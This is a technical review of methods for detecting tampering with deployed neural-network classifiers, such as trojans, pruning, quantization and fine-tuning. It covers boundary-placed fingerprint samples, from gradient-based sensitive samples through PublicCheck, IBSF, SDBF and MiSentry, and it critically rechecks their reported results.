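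The first experiments used the same three architectures as the ownership work, again trained on MNIST. Le Merrer and Trédan changed the models in five ways: trojaning, quantization, fine-tuning, compression and watermarking. For the watermark they used their own frontier stitching, which is a demanding test because it alters the model only slightly and is designed to keep its accuracy high.

MNIST is a limited test of the method because the images are small, there are only ten classes, and the three networks have between about 200,000 and 710,000 parameters. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore also tested five much larger public image models: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet. For these they compared only WGHT with the SM baseline and did not run BADV. The only change they applied to the models was flooring, a simplification of the weights.

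The large-model experiments therefore don't show whether, at that scale, adversarial attacks produce good markers or WGHT detects a trojan or a fine-tuned copy. Finding inputs near the boundary is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Schlögl and colleagues got within 10⁻⁶ of it on a 32-layer network. In 2019 it was still unknown how often a large model's labels for inputs at the boundary flip under realistic tampering.

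Later researchers tested this with other ways of reaching the decision boundary. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) used a generative model to place samples there without access to the weights. Bai and colleagues compared their 2024 method with *PublicCheck* and the gradient method, though not with *TamperNN*. In the 2026 experiments of Hoque and colleagues, three methods that place samples at decision boundaries produced label changes in 29% to 49% of cases, compared with 13.0% for gradient-based samples and 7.1% for ordinary images. Those averages cover six kinds of tampering on three large architectures. They support choosing samples close to the boundary, rather than samples whose outputs respond most to weight changes, when the host returns only a label. Le Merrer and Trédan later co-wrote *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues,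 2026), which applies the same principle to language models by using prompts for which two or more tokens are almost equally likely to begin the answer.

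## 2021–2023: other search methods and samples made without the weights

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tried other ways to search for sensitive samples. Some kept He and colleagues' sensitivity objective but replaced gradient ascent with a different solver. Others dropped the objective and looked directly for inputs on which the model's class scores tie, and one of these groups did so without access to the weights.

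### Constraint solving and Bayesian optimisation

In *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021), Docena, Wahl and colleagues treated the search as a logic problem. They used an SMT solver, a program that takes a list of equations and inequalities and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

Ideally, an owner would ask the solver for an input on which the reference model disagrees with every altered version of itself. This is too expensive to solve, because the condition covers all possible weight changes at once. Docena and colleagues instead described one type of tampering and asked for an input that reveals a typical case of it. They gave the solver these conditions:

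- Every neuron's total input is the weighted sum z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b, and its output is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.
- The sample is x₀ + γ, where x₀ is a real image and γ is a small change to its pixels, which the solver has to find.
- The reference model gives the sample a particular label.
- Tampering changes certain weights by amounts δ within a stated range.
- This change moves the output score by at least t.

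The last condition uses the logit because the formula that turns a score into a probability is hard for a solver to handle.

To detect a trojan, the owner has to guess how it alters the weights. The experiment assumed that the trojan raises 30% of the weights into the output neuron by between 0.05 and 0.25, and lowers the others or leaves them unchanged. The score changes by δ · h, where δ is the list of weight changes and h is the list of neuron outputs that feed into that layer, so the solver needs an input for which δ · h ≥ t. He and colleagues had in effect treated all directions of weight change as equally likely. Assuming a particular direction should make the sample better at detecting that attack, but the sample may miss an attack that changes the weights differently.

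The test network had hidden layers of 30, 20 and 10 neurons and distinguished stop signs from speed-limit signs in grey images of 14 × 14 pixels. Docena and colleagues used a speed-limit sign as x₀; the network gave it a 0.8% probability of being a stop sign. The solver found a sample in 71 seconds. A trojaned copy's probability for this sample differed from the reference model's by 7.44 percentage points. Storing the original weights at a different numerical precision changed the probability by less than 0.001 percentage points. Docena and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1 percentage point to allow for rounding differences between machines.

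A shift of 7.44 points may be visible only if the host returns probabilities, because the conditions required the sample's original label to be "speed limit" but didn't require the label to change after tampering. On two larger networks, the shifts were 83 and 99 points, which must have changed the label because the original probability of a stop sign was below 50%.

Most of the solver's work comes from the ReLU neurons, each of which can be active or inactive. The 60 in this network have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, about a billion billion. To reduce this work, Docena and colleagues ran the training images through the network and recorded how often each neuron was active. They first fixed every neuron in its more common state, which left a much simpler problem. If the solver found no solution, they freed the neuron whose state was least predictable and tried again. This method delays the unlikely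 combinations but doesn't exclude them, so given enough time the solver still finds a sample if one exists.

With this procedure, the solver found samples for five of six networks, compared with two without it. The largest of the five had 15,101 weights and biases. The solver ran out of resources on the sixth network, which had 25,051. The smallest MNIST network that Le Merrer and Trédan had tested two years earlier was about eight times the size of the sixth network.

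The solver is more flexible than gradient ascent because an owner can impose any condition that can be written in the solver's language. For example, the set of allowed images can consist of several separate pieces, where a gradient search can get stuck. If the solver finishes without finding a sample, no image satisfies the conditions, whereas a suitable image may still exist after a gradient search fails. But the experiments don't show that the solver's samples detect more changes than gradient-based ones, and practical image classifiers are far too large for the method.

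According to Bai and colleagues, Kuttichira and colleagues (2022) applied Bayesian optimisation to the same sensitivity objective. This technique builds a statistical model that predicts the objective's value for each untried input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. At each step, it evaluates an input whose predicted value is high or very uncertain, then updates the statistical model with the result.

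This means that the owner needs the value of the sensitivity S at each input but not its slope with respect to each pixel, which removes one of the two differentiations in the gradient method. The search can also leave a region where S is almost flat, because it also tries inputs where S is still uncertain. However, S consists of gradients with respect to the weights, so the owner still needs white-box access. Bayesian optimisation also tends to work poorly with more than a few dozen variables, and even an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an owner would probably have to search over a smaller set of variables that determine the image.

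### Making all the classes tie

Aramoon, Chen and Qu (2021), in *AID*, generated what they call edge-points. As Bai and colleagues describe the method, it makes the scores of all the classes as equal as possible by minimising their variance,

(1/C) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²,

where zᵢ is the logit of class i, z̄ is the average logit and C is the number of classes. When all the logits are equal, every class has probability 1/C. With at most four edge-points and only top-1 labels, Aramoon and colleagues report detecting eight kinds of change, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, with no false positives. He and colleagues had needed about eight samples to detect compression almost every time, so this is an improvement if the compressed models in the two studies were equally hard to detect.

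Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, evened out the probabilities instead. They started from an observation about training: a model repeatedly learns and forgets certain images, and its class probabilities for those images are unusually even. An owner rarely has a record of the training process, so they take ordinary images and alter them to minimise

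D = Σᵢ pᵢ (pᵢ − 1/C)².

D is a variance in which each class is weighted by its probability, and it is zero only if every class has probability 1/C. With ten classes, D is 0.81 for an image that the model classifies with certainty, 0.16 for a two-way tie and 0.054 for a three-way tie. A search that minimises D can therefore lower it further after reaching a boundary between two classes.

Each step of the search is

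x ← x − ε · sign(∇ₓD),

with ε set to 0.0001 or 0.00001, and the experiments used up to 10,000 steps. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would increase D. This must be a slip, since the probabilities in the experiments became more even.)

Like the sensitivity S, D barely changes where the model is nearly certain, whereas the logit variance still does. If one of ten classes has a logit 10 higher than the rest, the logit variance changes by about 1.8 for each unit of change in that logit, and D by only about 0.001. D's small gradient doesn't shorten the steps that Yin and colleagues take, since they use only its sign.

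They call the search black-box because it relies on the model's output probabilities. But it also uses the gradient of D with respect to every pixel, which someone who sees only outputs would have to estimate. An image from TinyImageNet, one of their four datasets, has 12,288 pixel values, so estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would take over 12,000 queries per step. They completed 10,000 steps in about 160 seconds on one graphics card, which would have required more than 700,000 queries a second, so they probably computed the gradient from the weights.

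To test the samples, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on ordinary training images and, separately, added Gaussian noise to all its weights. The table gives the share of labels that changed under the mildest setting of each test, which was a learning rate of 0.00001 for fine-tuning and the smallest standard deviation they tried for the noise.

| Dataset and model | Fine-tuning, ordinary images | Fine-tuning, altered samples | Standard deviation of noise | Noise, ordinary images | Noise, altered samples |
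|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.06% | 74% | 0.0001 | 0.00% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.21% | 75% | 0.0001 | 0.05% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 4.91% | 83% | 0.001 | 2.12% | 56% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-19 | 2.90% | 50% | 0.0001 | 1.47% | 22% |

Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so a single sample on a boundary between two classes would detect it at most half the time. Three of the four noise results are above 50%, which suggests that most of these samples are near a tie between more than two classes. The result for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, is only 22%. It rises to 94% when the noise is ten times stronger, so the samples were probably too far from a tie for the weakest noise to change their predicted classes. With a detection rate of 22%, an owner would need 19 independent samples to bring the chance of missing the change below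 1%.

Raising the fine-tuning learning rate a hundredfold, to 0.001, increased the share of changed labels by only three to six percentage points. The samples may be so close to a tie that almost any change to the network changes their labels. Another possible reason is that these networks use batch normalisation, in which layers rescale their inputs using stored averages. Fine-tuning normally updates those averages at a pace that doesn't depend on the learning rate. A test should flag those updates too, but if they caused the label changes, the experiment is weaker evidence about tiny weight changes than the learning rates suggest.

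The TinyImageNet samples may also be difficult to store. Their pixels typically differ from those of the original images by less than half a brightness level on the usual 256-level scale (a signal-to-noise ratio of 55 dB). Saving such a sample as an ordinary image file would round away much of the alteration and could move the sample off the tie. An owner would have to send the pixels at higher precision or search among whole-number brightness levels from the start.

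### PublicCheck: a search without the weights

Wang and colleagues wanted samples that anybody could use to check a service, and a way to make them from the model's outputs alone. *PublicCheck* alters an image by means of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds an image from the code. Small changes to the code alter features such as texture and colour, so the result looks more natural than an image with noise added to its pixels. The procedure has five steps:

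1. Encode a real image x as a code z.
2. Find the smallest change to z for which the reference model gives the rebuilt image a different label.
3. Draw random changes from a normal distribution centred on that value, with standard deviation σ, and rebuild an image from each.
4. Discard any image that looks too different from ordinary images of its class, and pick one of the rest at random.
5. Record the reference model's label for it.

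The samples fall on both sides of the boundary that separates the original class from its nearest rival. To find that boundary in step 2, Wang and colleagues minimise

L = max(0, log f_y − max log f_c),

where f_y is the probability of the original class and the inner maximum covers all the other classes. L falls to zero when another class catches up. Since they can't differentiate the model, they estimate the slope from random trials. If μ is the centre of the trials and Δz is one of them, the slope is the average of L · (Δz − μ)/σ², and μ moves in the opposite direction. The search generally takes fewer than 100 rounds.

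This loss uses class probabilities, so the search needs grey-box access to the reference model, although Wang and colleagues call it black-box. A simpler search along one line would need only labels. An owner could start with two codes on that line whose images have different labels, then repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half in which the label changes. Twenty queries narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. A tester needs only top-1 labels to check the deployed model.

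The method's autoencoder also needs data similar to the model's training data. Wang and colleagues used 20% of the available training images for it in their main experiments. Cutting that to 5% lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, although the rebuilt images were less accurate.

They tested against three kinds of backdoor, and against pruning 15% to 24% of the weights and then retraining. Samples closer to the boundary worked better. A single sample detected tampering 65.1% of the time with σ = 0.01, 59.0% with the default of 0.05, and 30.3% with 0.5. At the default, five samples detected every modified model.

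Two samples at the default setting had a detection rate of 94.9%, while two independent samples that each succeed 59.0% of the time would reach only 83.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that each additional sample tests a different part of the boundary, but that alone would give roughly the 83.2% expected of independent samples. Two samples on opposite sides of the same stretch of boundary could do better, as in the two-weight example. But the procedure starts from several randomly chosen images, so most pairs probably don't share a stretch, and the high rate for two samples remains hard to explain.

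Wang and colleagues report that two of their samples detected compression of a CIFAR-10 classifier 98% of the time, compared with about 84.4% for two gradient-based samples. He and colleagues had published the same 84.4% figure for a different network, whose weights they had reduced to 8 bits. If Wang and colleagues took the figure from that paper, they are comparing two different kinds of compression on two different models.

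A variant of *PublicCheck* searches on a substitute for the reference model. The tester trains the substitute on similar data, makes a tampered copy of it, and looks for images that the two label differently. For backdoors, this raised the one-sample detection rate by 22 percentage points on MNIST and by about 11 on CIFAR-10. The substitute probably does better than the real model because the tampered copy shows which way an attack moves the decision boundary.

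### Simulated attacks on an ensemble

*Verifying Integrity of Deep Ensemble Models by Lossless Black-box Watermarking* (Lin and Wu, 2022) also relies on simulated tampering to check ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. The paper studies image classifiers in which three networks each vote for a class and the majority wins. If someone alters one network, the other two can outvote it, so an input that would reveal the change in that network alone may not reveal it in the ensemble.

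For each network i, they made six altered copies and computed

ρᵢ(x) = the share of the six copies that label x differently from the original network.

They kept an image if ρᵢ was at least 2/3 for at least two of the three networks. They made the altered copies either by fine-tuning or by pruning 1% to 30% of the weights and then fine-tuning. The candidates were either 10,000 images of random noise or 10,000 photographs or digits unrelated to the classifier's task, and about 11% passed. Like the WGHT algorithm in *TamperNN*, this approach needs no gradients, but the owner has to train 18 altered networks for each type of tampering.

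Lin and Wu then altered the ensembles in the same two ways, using separate data. When they altered only one network, the ensemble's label changed on between 12% and 49% of the samples from unrelated datasets. An owner would need between 7 and 37 independent samples to bring the chance of missing the change below 1%. Accuracy hardly changed, and in some cases went up slightly.

Samples made from random noise were less reliable. In one set of 1,052 for the MNIST ensemble, only two revealed that the ResNet-18 network had been pruned and fine-tuned. Lin and Wu infer that ResNet-18 reacts less than the other networks to noise images. Voting could also explain the low count. A change in one network can't alter the result if all three networks agreed on the image, or if the other two had already outvoted the changed network. The selection rule doesn't depend on the votes, so it can keep many images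 that are useless for detecting a change in a particular network. An owner could improve it by choosing images on which different networks are in the majority.

The owner also has to exclude images on which all three networks disagree. The ensemble settles such ties at random, so an unchanged ensemble could give a different answer the second time.

The test attacks were of the same types as the simulated ones, so the results don't show how well the samples would detect a backdoor or a bit flip. Lin and Wu suggest that an owner could make use of this dependence on the simulated attacks by also simulating harmless changes and choosing samples that detect only the harmful ones.

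### The dispute over making samples without the weights

Wang and colleagues object to tests that only a model's developer can run. In their scenario, a developer licenses a model to an agent, who deploys it with a cloud provider and sells access to clients. The agent and the clients have reason to check the model, but they may have only an encrypted file or a sealed program. Some models also have no usable gradients. If the cloud provider runs the check, it can falsify the result. Wang and colleagues want each client to be able to obtain a few fresh samples, use them once, and compare the answers.

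Bai and colleagues also want the public to be able to check deployed models, but they think making samples without the weights has a negligible practical advantage, because the owner, or a delegate with access to the model, can use the weights to make the samples and then give the samples to a trusted third party to distribute. They also see a risk in making samples by querying a model that the tester can't inspect, because someone may already have altered it. If so, the fingerprint would contain the altered model's answers, and that model would pass every later test.

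In *PublicCheck*, the developer sends the licensed model and a sample of training data to an independent server, which trains the autoencoder and maintains the supply of samples. A developer who trusts the server with the model could presumably let it use the weights too. Clients would receive the samples in the same way and could check the service just as easily.

The same arrangement largely addresses the concern about earlier tampering, because the samples come from the developer's copy rather than the live service. The concern still applies to anyone who makes samples by querying a model the host already has.

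Yin and colleagues give another reason to avoid using the weights. An owner who often makes new samples from the gradients may expose information about the parameters, which an attacker could use to construct adversarial examples. This matters mainly when the owner delegates the work instead of making the samples on their own machine.

Making samples without the weights is most useful when the owner won't cooperate, or when the owner is also the host and so the party who would supply the samples is the one under suspicion. The tester can then only query the live service, and can find out whether the model has changed since monitoring began, but not whether it was the advertised model at that time.

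## 2024–2025: points where many classes meet, and steep boundaries

A decision boundary usually separates two classes, but three or more can also tie for the highest score. In Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting (IBSF), a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, the owner chooses the number of classes that should tie, K. The method then places samples near a K-intersecting boundary, where the K most probable classes have nearly equal probabilities. *PublicCheck* uses ties between two classes and *AID* uses ties among all of them, while IBSF allows any number in between.

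### The partial-entropy objective

The owner starts from an ordinary image and selects K classes, by default the K to which the reference model gives the highest probabilities. The search then maximises the partial entropy

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum covers only the K selected classes. Each step follows the gradient of H with respect to the pixels:

x ← Clip(x + η ∇ₓH).

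Here η is the step size, and Clip pulls the image back if it has moved more than a distance ε from the original.

For three or more selected classes, H is highest when they have equal probabilities and the other classes have almost none, as Bai and colleagues say. Their claim is not true for two classes. Each term −y log y peaks at y = 1/e, about 0.37. Three probabilities of that size would add up to 1.10, which is impossible, so for K ≥ 3 the maximum is at 1/K each. Two classes can both reach 1/e, which leaves about 0.26 for the rest and gives an H of 0.736, slightly more than the 0.693 from an even split between the two.

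The two selected classes still have the highest probabilities in that case, since no other class can exceed 0.26. But a third class may come close to them, so a K = 2 sample can be sensitive to more than one boundary.

Bai and colleagues describe their objective as more efficient than the variances minimised in *AID* and by Yin and colleagues, but its slope only partly supports this. In the earlier example of a ten-class model that gives one class a logit 10 higher than the rest, the entropy over all ten classes changes by about 0.004 per unit change in that logit. Yin and colleagues' measure changes less, but the logit variance in *AID* changes far more. An entropy search can therefore also start slowly from an image that the model classifies with near certainty.

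### Does a tie among more classes react more?

Bai and colleagues offer a proof that sensitivity increases with K. They measure sensitivity by the expected cross-entropy between the predictions before and after tampering,

E[−Σᵢ (yᵢ + Δyᵢ) log yᵢ],

where Δyᵢ is the change in the probability of class i. They assume that tampering is equally likely to shift the boundary near the sample in any direction, and conclude that each Δyᵢ averages to zero. The expression then reduces to −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ, the entropy of the original prediction. For K classes with probability 1/K each, this is log K, which increases with K.

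The expression has the same value even when nothing changes. If every Δyᵢ is zero, a two-way tie still scores 0.69 and a ten-way tie 2.30. The proof therefore ranks samples by the reference model's uncertainty about them, and it doesn't show that outputs change more for the more uncertain samples.

Another version of the abstract, in *Boundary Intersection Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* by Bai, He and colleagues, defines sensitivity by changes in cross-entropy loss. Subtracting the value for an unchanged model would remove the flaw but leave only −Σᵢ E[Δyᵢ] log yᵢ. If each Δyᵢ averages to zero, as assumed, this expression is zero for every sample and can't rank them.

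The conclusion can be rescued with a different measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the new prediction, and it is zero when the prediction stays the same. Suppose that tampering changes the logits independently, each with mean zero and a small variance σ². The expected divergence is then approximately

(σ²/2)(1 − Σᵢ yᵢ²),

which equals (σ²/2)(1 − 1/K) at a K-way tie. It rises from 0.25σ² for two classes to 0.45σ² for ten. A ten-way tie does react more, by a factor of 1.8 instead of the 3.3 that the entropies suggest, provided that the logits vary equally at both samples.

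A simpler argument is based directly on labels. As an idealisation, suppose that K logits are exactly tied and that tampering is equally likely to make any of them the largest. The original label then stays the same with probability 1/K, so it changes 50% of the time for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Going from ten classes to a hundred adds only nine percentage points.

Real tampering may favour one class. In the extreme case, it raises that class's score and leaves the others alone. A tied sample's label then changes only if that class is in the tie and isn't already the predicted one. If every class is equally likely to be in the tie, the probability of a change is (K − 1)/C for a K-way tie in a model with C classes. With ten classes, that is 10% at K = 2 and 90% at K = 10, so a larger K helps even more against a one-sided change.

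This seems to contradict the 2019 sensitivity measure, in which the factor that depends on the probabilities is 0.25 for a two-way tie and only 0.09 for a ten-way tie. That measure adds up squared changes in probability. At a ten-way tie, each probability is only 0.1 and changes by small amounts. But a small change is enough to change the label, so an owner who sees only labels should prefer the ten-way tie.

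### Detection with two to 500 tied classes

Bai and colleagues tested IBSF on a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), a seven-layer network trained on the GTSRB traffic signs, and a DenseNet121 trained on ImageNet. They altered each model in six ways:

- a BadNets backdoor, with a small square trigger in the corner of the image;
- a trojan with the same kind of trigger;
- pruning of 20%, followed by fine-tuning to recover accuracy;
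- a flip of the single most damaging bit;
- a degradation attack that mislabels one training image and fine-tunes all the layers;
- a targeted attack that relabels one training image and fine-tunes only the last layer.

The evaluation used ten altered copies of the model for each attack, with 100 tests per copy. Each test used one or five samples drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. The 1,000 tests per attack therefore cover many draws but only ten instances of tampering.

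The two attacks based on a single training image were among the hardest to detect. For the targeted attack on CIFAR10, one sample detected the change in 35.7% of tests at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10, compared with the 50% and 90% predicted by the idealised argument. Both measured rates are a little over 70% of the prediction, so the proportional gain from extra classes is about what the argument implies, although the match could be a coincidence. The measured rates would be lower than predicted if samples stopped short of an exact tie or if tampering treated the classes unequally.

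If the samples are independent, an owner would need 11 of them at K = 2 to bring the missing rate for that attack below 1%, and five at K = 10. Bai and colleagues report perfect detection with five samples in every case once K was above 8 on CIFAR10 and GTSRB, or above 6 on ImageNet. Five independent samples that each detect the targeted attack 65.2% of the time should have missed it in about five of the 1,000 tests, so either the samples complement one another or the reported rate is rounded.

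The comparison with the 2019 gradient method used the same limit on pixel changes for both methods, so IBSF's advantage doesn't come from altering the images more. Against trojans, the gradient method beat IBSF at K = 2 by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 2.1 on GTSRB. IBSF overtook it as K rose to 10, leading by up to 16.7 points on CIFAR10 and 18.5 on GTSRB.

IBSF at K = 2 performed about as well as *PublicCheck*, which also places samples where two classes meet. At K = 10, its detection rate for targeted attacks was 132% higher than that of *PublicCheck* on CIFAR10, 89% higher on GTSRB and 47% higher on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues list no K = 10 setting for ImageNet, so the 47% figure may be for another K. The CIFAR10 result implies that a *PublicCheck* sample detected about 28% of targeted attacks.

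The experiments leave out *AID* and the method of Yin and colleagues, which also look for ties among all the classes. The results support using many-way ties, but they don't show that partial entropy finds better ones than the earlier objectives.

An owner may still prefer a K below the maximum. A ten-class model has 210 groups of six classes that could tie but only one group of ten, and Bai and colleagues argue that this variety makes the test harder to evade. They also tried an attacker who trains the tampered model to keep its original labels on 1,000 of their own IBSF samples. This lowered the detection rate of a separate set of samples by only about 10%.

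### Pairs on opposite sides of a boundary

Samples at two-way ties have another way past the 50% limit, which is to use two of them on opposite sides of the same boundary. *PublicCheck* produces samples on both sides but pairs them only by chance. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) describes a method that makes matched pairs. Despite the title, the method leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It works as follows:

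1. Use a secret key to generate an extra layer that combines the model's N class scores into two.
2. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the two scores are nearly equal and as large as possible.
3. Move the image across the boundary in very small steps, using the sign of the gradient as in the fast gradient sign method.
4. Save the last image before the crossing and the first one after it.

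The extra layer gives each user a different key, which limits the damage if someone leaks their samples. It also requires a tie between only two scores, which is easier to reach than a tie among N. To support the second point, the paper reports how unequal the logits remained after 1,000 steps of searching for a tie among all classes. Their coefficient of variation (spread divided by average) was 0.07 with ten classes, 4.46 with 43 and 41.95 with 102.

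These figures are less informative than they look, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the average logit, and therefore the coefficient, without changing any probability. A value of 41.95 may mean only that the average logit was close to zero.

The extra layer also makes it unclear what the host has to return. A tester needs all N class scores to apply the layer, and a host that returns only a label doesn't supply them. Two of the original classes don't generally tie at a point where the two combined scores tie. In the experiments, a change in the top-1 label counts as a detection, but if that label comes from the extra layer, the method doesn't work on a label-only service.

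The main experiment planted a backdoor by training each model on ten marked images along with normal ones. The table compares matched pairs with two randomly chosen samples from earlier methods, so each test uses two queries. The ordinary-image column gives the rate for a single image.

| Dataset and model | One ordinary image | Two samples, Yin and colleagues | Two samples, *AID* | Matched pair |
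|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 0.86% | 86.13% | 85.40% | 99.59% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 0.00% | 73.66% | 74.93% | 92.61% |
| Flowers102, ResNet152 | 3.20% | 47.60% | 48.47% | 99.20% |

The gap is widest for Flowers102, which has 102 classes. Single samples from the earlier methods detected the backdoor less than 30% of the time on Flowers102, compared with over 60% on CIFAR10. These detection rates are better evidence than the logit figures that a tie among all classes becomes hard to reach as the number of classes grows.

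Pairs also detected very light fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁹ changed none of the labels of ordinary images, but pairs detected it 77.56% of the time on ResNet18 and 74.01% on ResNet152. They did worse on VGG16 at a rate of 10⁻⁸, detecting 51.43% of changes, while two *AID* samples detected 75.64%. The search for pairs crossed VGG16's boundary in steps of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times larger than the steps used for the other models. The VGG16 pairs were therefore probably farther apart, so the boundary could move without passing either image.

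At a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, pairs still succeeded 49.71% of the time on ResNet18. This is hard to attribute to the weights alone, because a 32-bit number near 0.01 can't register a change below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With plain gradient descent, rounding would erase most updates to weights of that size. Some of the flips may have come from smaller weights, from the averages stored in batch normalisation layers, or from rounding differences between runs.

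Matched pairs of samples had little advantage over two random samples when the change was 8-bit quantization. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* suggests that two random samples gain more from being independent than two matched samples do.

### Making the boundary steep

Placing a sample near a tie reduces its margin, but the label flips only if tampering shifts the model's output by more than that margin. Entropy doesn't measure the size of this shift. An input whose two leading logits are both 2 and another whose two leading logits are both 20 can have the same 50–50 prediction, and so the same entropy.

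Suppose two inputs have logits of (2.1, 2) and (20.1, 20), so the first class leads by 0.1 in both. If the bias terms are zero, reducing the first class's weights by 1% changes the logits to (2.079, 2) and (19.899, 20), so only the second input's label changes.

Steep-Decision-Boundary Fingerprinting (SDBF), which Bai and colleagues published in 2025, looks for inputs of the second kind. It combines boundary placement with the gradient-defined sensitivity of the 2019 method. As Hoque and colleagues describe it, the search minimises

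Var(z) − λ‖z‖₂,

where z is the list of the K highest logits and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the logits equal, and the second makes them large.

An input can keep several classes tied and still have large logits, because raising all the logits by the same amount doesn't change the classifier's probabilities. Apart from any bias term, a large logit requires strong activity in the neurons that feed the last layer. If h is the vector of those neurons' outputs and the tampering is a random change to the last layer's weights, the logits typically change in proportion to ‖h‖. The search can therefore use the size of the logits as a substitute for the size of the gradient, which is easier to compute because it avoids differentiating twice.

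*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* gives a similar reason for raising the logits and extends it to earlier layers, since a weight's gradient also depends on the activity of the neuron that feeds it. The extension is weaker because the gradient for an early weight is the product of that activity and the derivatives of all the later layers, and large final logits don't guarantee a large product.

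Steepness helps because real searches stop slightly short of an exact tie, where it would add nothing. With two classes and a normally distributed response, a sample whose margin equals the standard deviation of the response flips 16% of the time. Doubling the original response raises this to 31%, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 46%, close to the 50% limit for a single sample between two classes.

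For tests with several samples, Bai and colleagues add a Max Boundary Coverage Strategy, which makes the samples more diverse across the decision boundary. Its role is similar to that of neuron coverage in the 2019 method.

On ImageNet, they measured the following detection rates for a single sample.

| Change to the model | 2019 gradient method | *PublicCheck* | IBSF, K = 2 | IBSF, K = 10 | SDBF, K = 2 | SDBF, K = 10 |
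|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 35.4% | 42.5% | 56.3% | 88.7% | 62.1% | 91.4% |
| Unlearning of training data | 43.1% | 59.4% | 68.8% | 89.2% | 76.4% | 93.9% |
| Targeted attack | 50.2% | 65.2% | 75.6% | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.7% |
| Continued training on new data | 56.8% | 55.9% | 66.1% | 90.5% | 73.9% | 93.5% |
| Backdoor | 67.1% | 82.4% | 84.9% | 91.2% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
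| Pruning | 72.2% | 79.6% | 85.5% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Quantization | 81.2% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Different architecture | 82.6% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 91.2% | 96.1% |
| Bit flips | 91.2% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 94.2% |

In these results, most of the improvement comes from tying more classes. Averaged over the nine changes, raising the number of tied classes, K, from 2 to 10 adds 13 percentage points to IBSF and 11 to SDBF. Switching from IBSF to SDBF, which makes the boundary steeper, adds 4.5 points at K = 2 but only 2.3 at K = 10.

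Many of these rates are above the 50% and 90% that the idealised argument gives for two and ten classes. That argument covers only the tied classes, but an ImageNet model has hundreds of others, and a large enough change can make one of them the top prediction. In the extreme case, bit flips left the models unable to classify any input properly, so the number of tied classes made little difference.

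Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial attacks, makes its boundaries smoother, so some models might have no steep boundaries to find. Bai and colleagues tried SDBF on two adversarially trained CIFAR10 models, with about 20 and 50 million parameters. Detection fell slightly at K = 2 but remained effective for larger K. They suggest that adversarial training smooths the boundary between an image's true class and one other class, without directly smoothing the points where three or more classes meet.

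### Samples trained on simulated tampering

*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiSentry, which uses examples of tampering, unlike IBSF and SDBF. According to Hoque and colleagues, it builds a collection of modified versions of the reference model and alters images to maximise the difference between the original's predictions and theirs. WGHT and the ensemble method of Lin and Wu also relied on altered copies, but they only selected from existing images instead of optimising the pixels.

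The samples may detect only the kinds of tampering in the collection. MiSentry uses meta-learning, a group of techniques intended to help a model apply what it learns on some tasks to new ones. The accompanying code, CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, covers many kinds of changes, including fine-tuning, distillation, quantization, poisoning and unlearning. It can also freeze a model's last layers and train the rest, a case that the 2019 experiments didn't cover.

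MiSentry also keeps the entropy of each sample's prediction within the range of ordinary images, so that the queries look less unusual to the host. This conflicts with placing samples at ties, because a ten-way tie has an entropy of 2.30, while an ordinary image that the model classifies confidently has an entropy near zero.

In the ImageNet comparison by Bai and colleagues, a single MiSentry sample detected between 84.9% and 93.8% of changes, depending on the type of change. It did much better than IBSF at K = 2 and slightly worse than IBSF at K = 10.

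### A comparison by another group

IBSF, MiSentry and SDBF come from overlapping teams, so an independent test is useful. Hoque and colleagues made 500 samples with each method for each of nine combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 30 modified models per combination. The table compares their average flip rates with the SDBF paper's ImageNet averages, which use K = 10 for IBSF and SDBF. The last column applies the missing-rate formula to Hoque and colleagues' averages. Its values are probably too low, for the same reason as the earlier counts for ordinary images.

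| Method | ImageNet average, SDBF paper | Average, Hoque and colleagues | Queries for a missing rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 93.9% | 49.4% | 7 |
| IBSF | 91.6% | 45.8% | 8 |
| *PublicCheck* | 72.3% | 29.4% | 14 |
| MiSentry | 89.9% | 20.8% | 20 |
| 2019 gradient method | 64.4% | 13.0% | 34 |
| Ordinary images | not reported | 7.1% | 63 |

The independent results confirm that IBSF and SDBF clearly outperform the 2019 method and *PublicCheck* when the host returns only a label, but they don't confirm detection rates above 90% from a single sample. The two averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different models and kinds of tampering, and the independent test may have included milder changes. Still, an owner who planned for one or two queries based on the higher figures could miss many changes.

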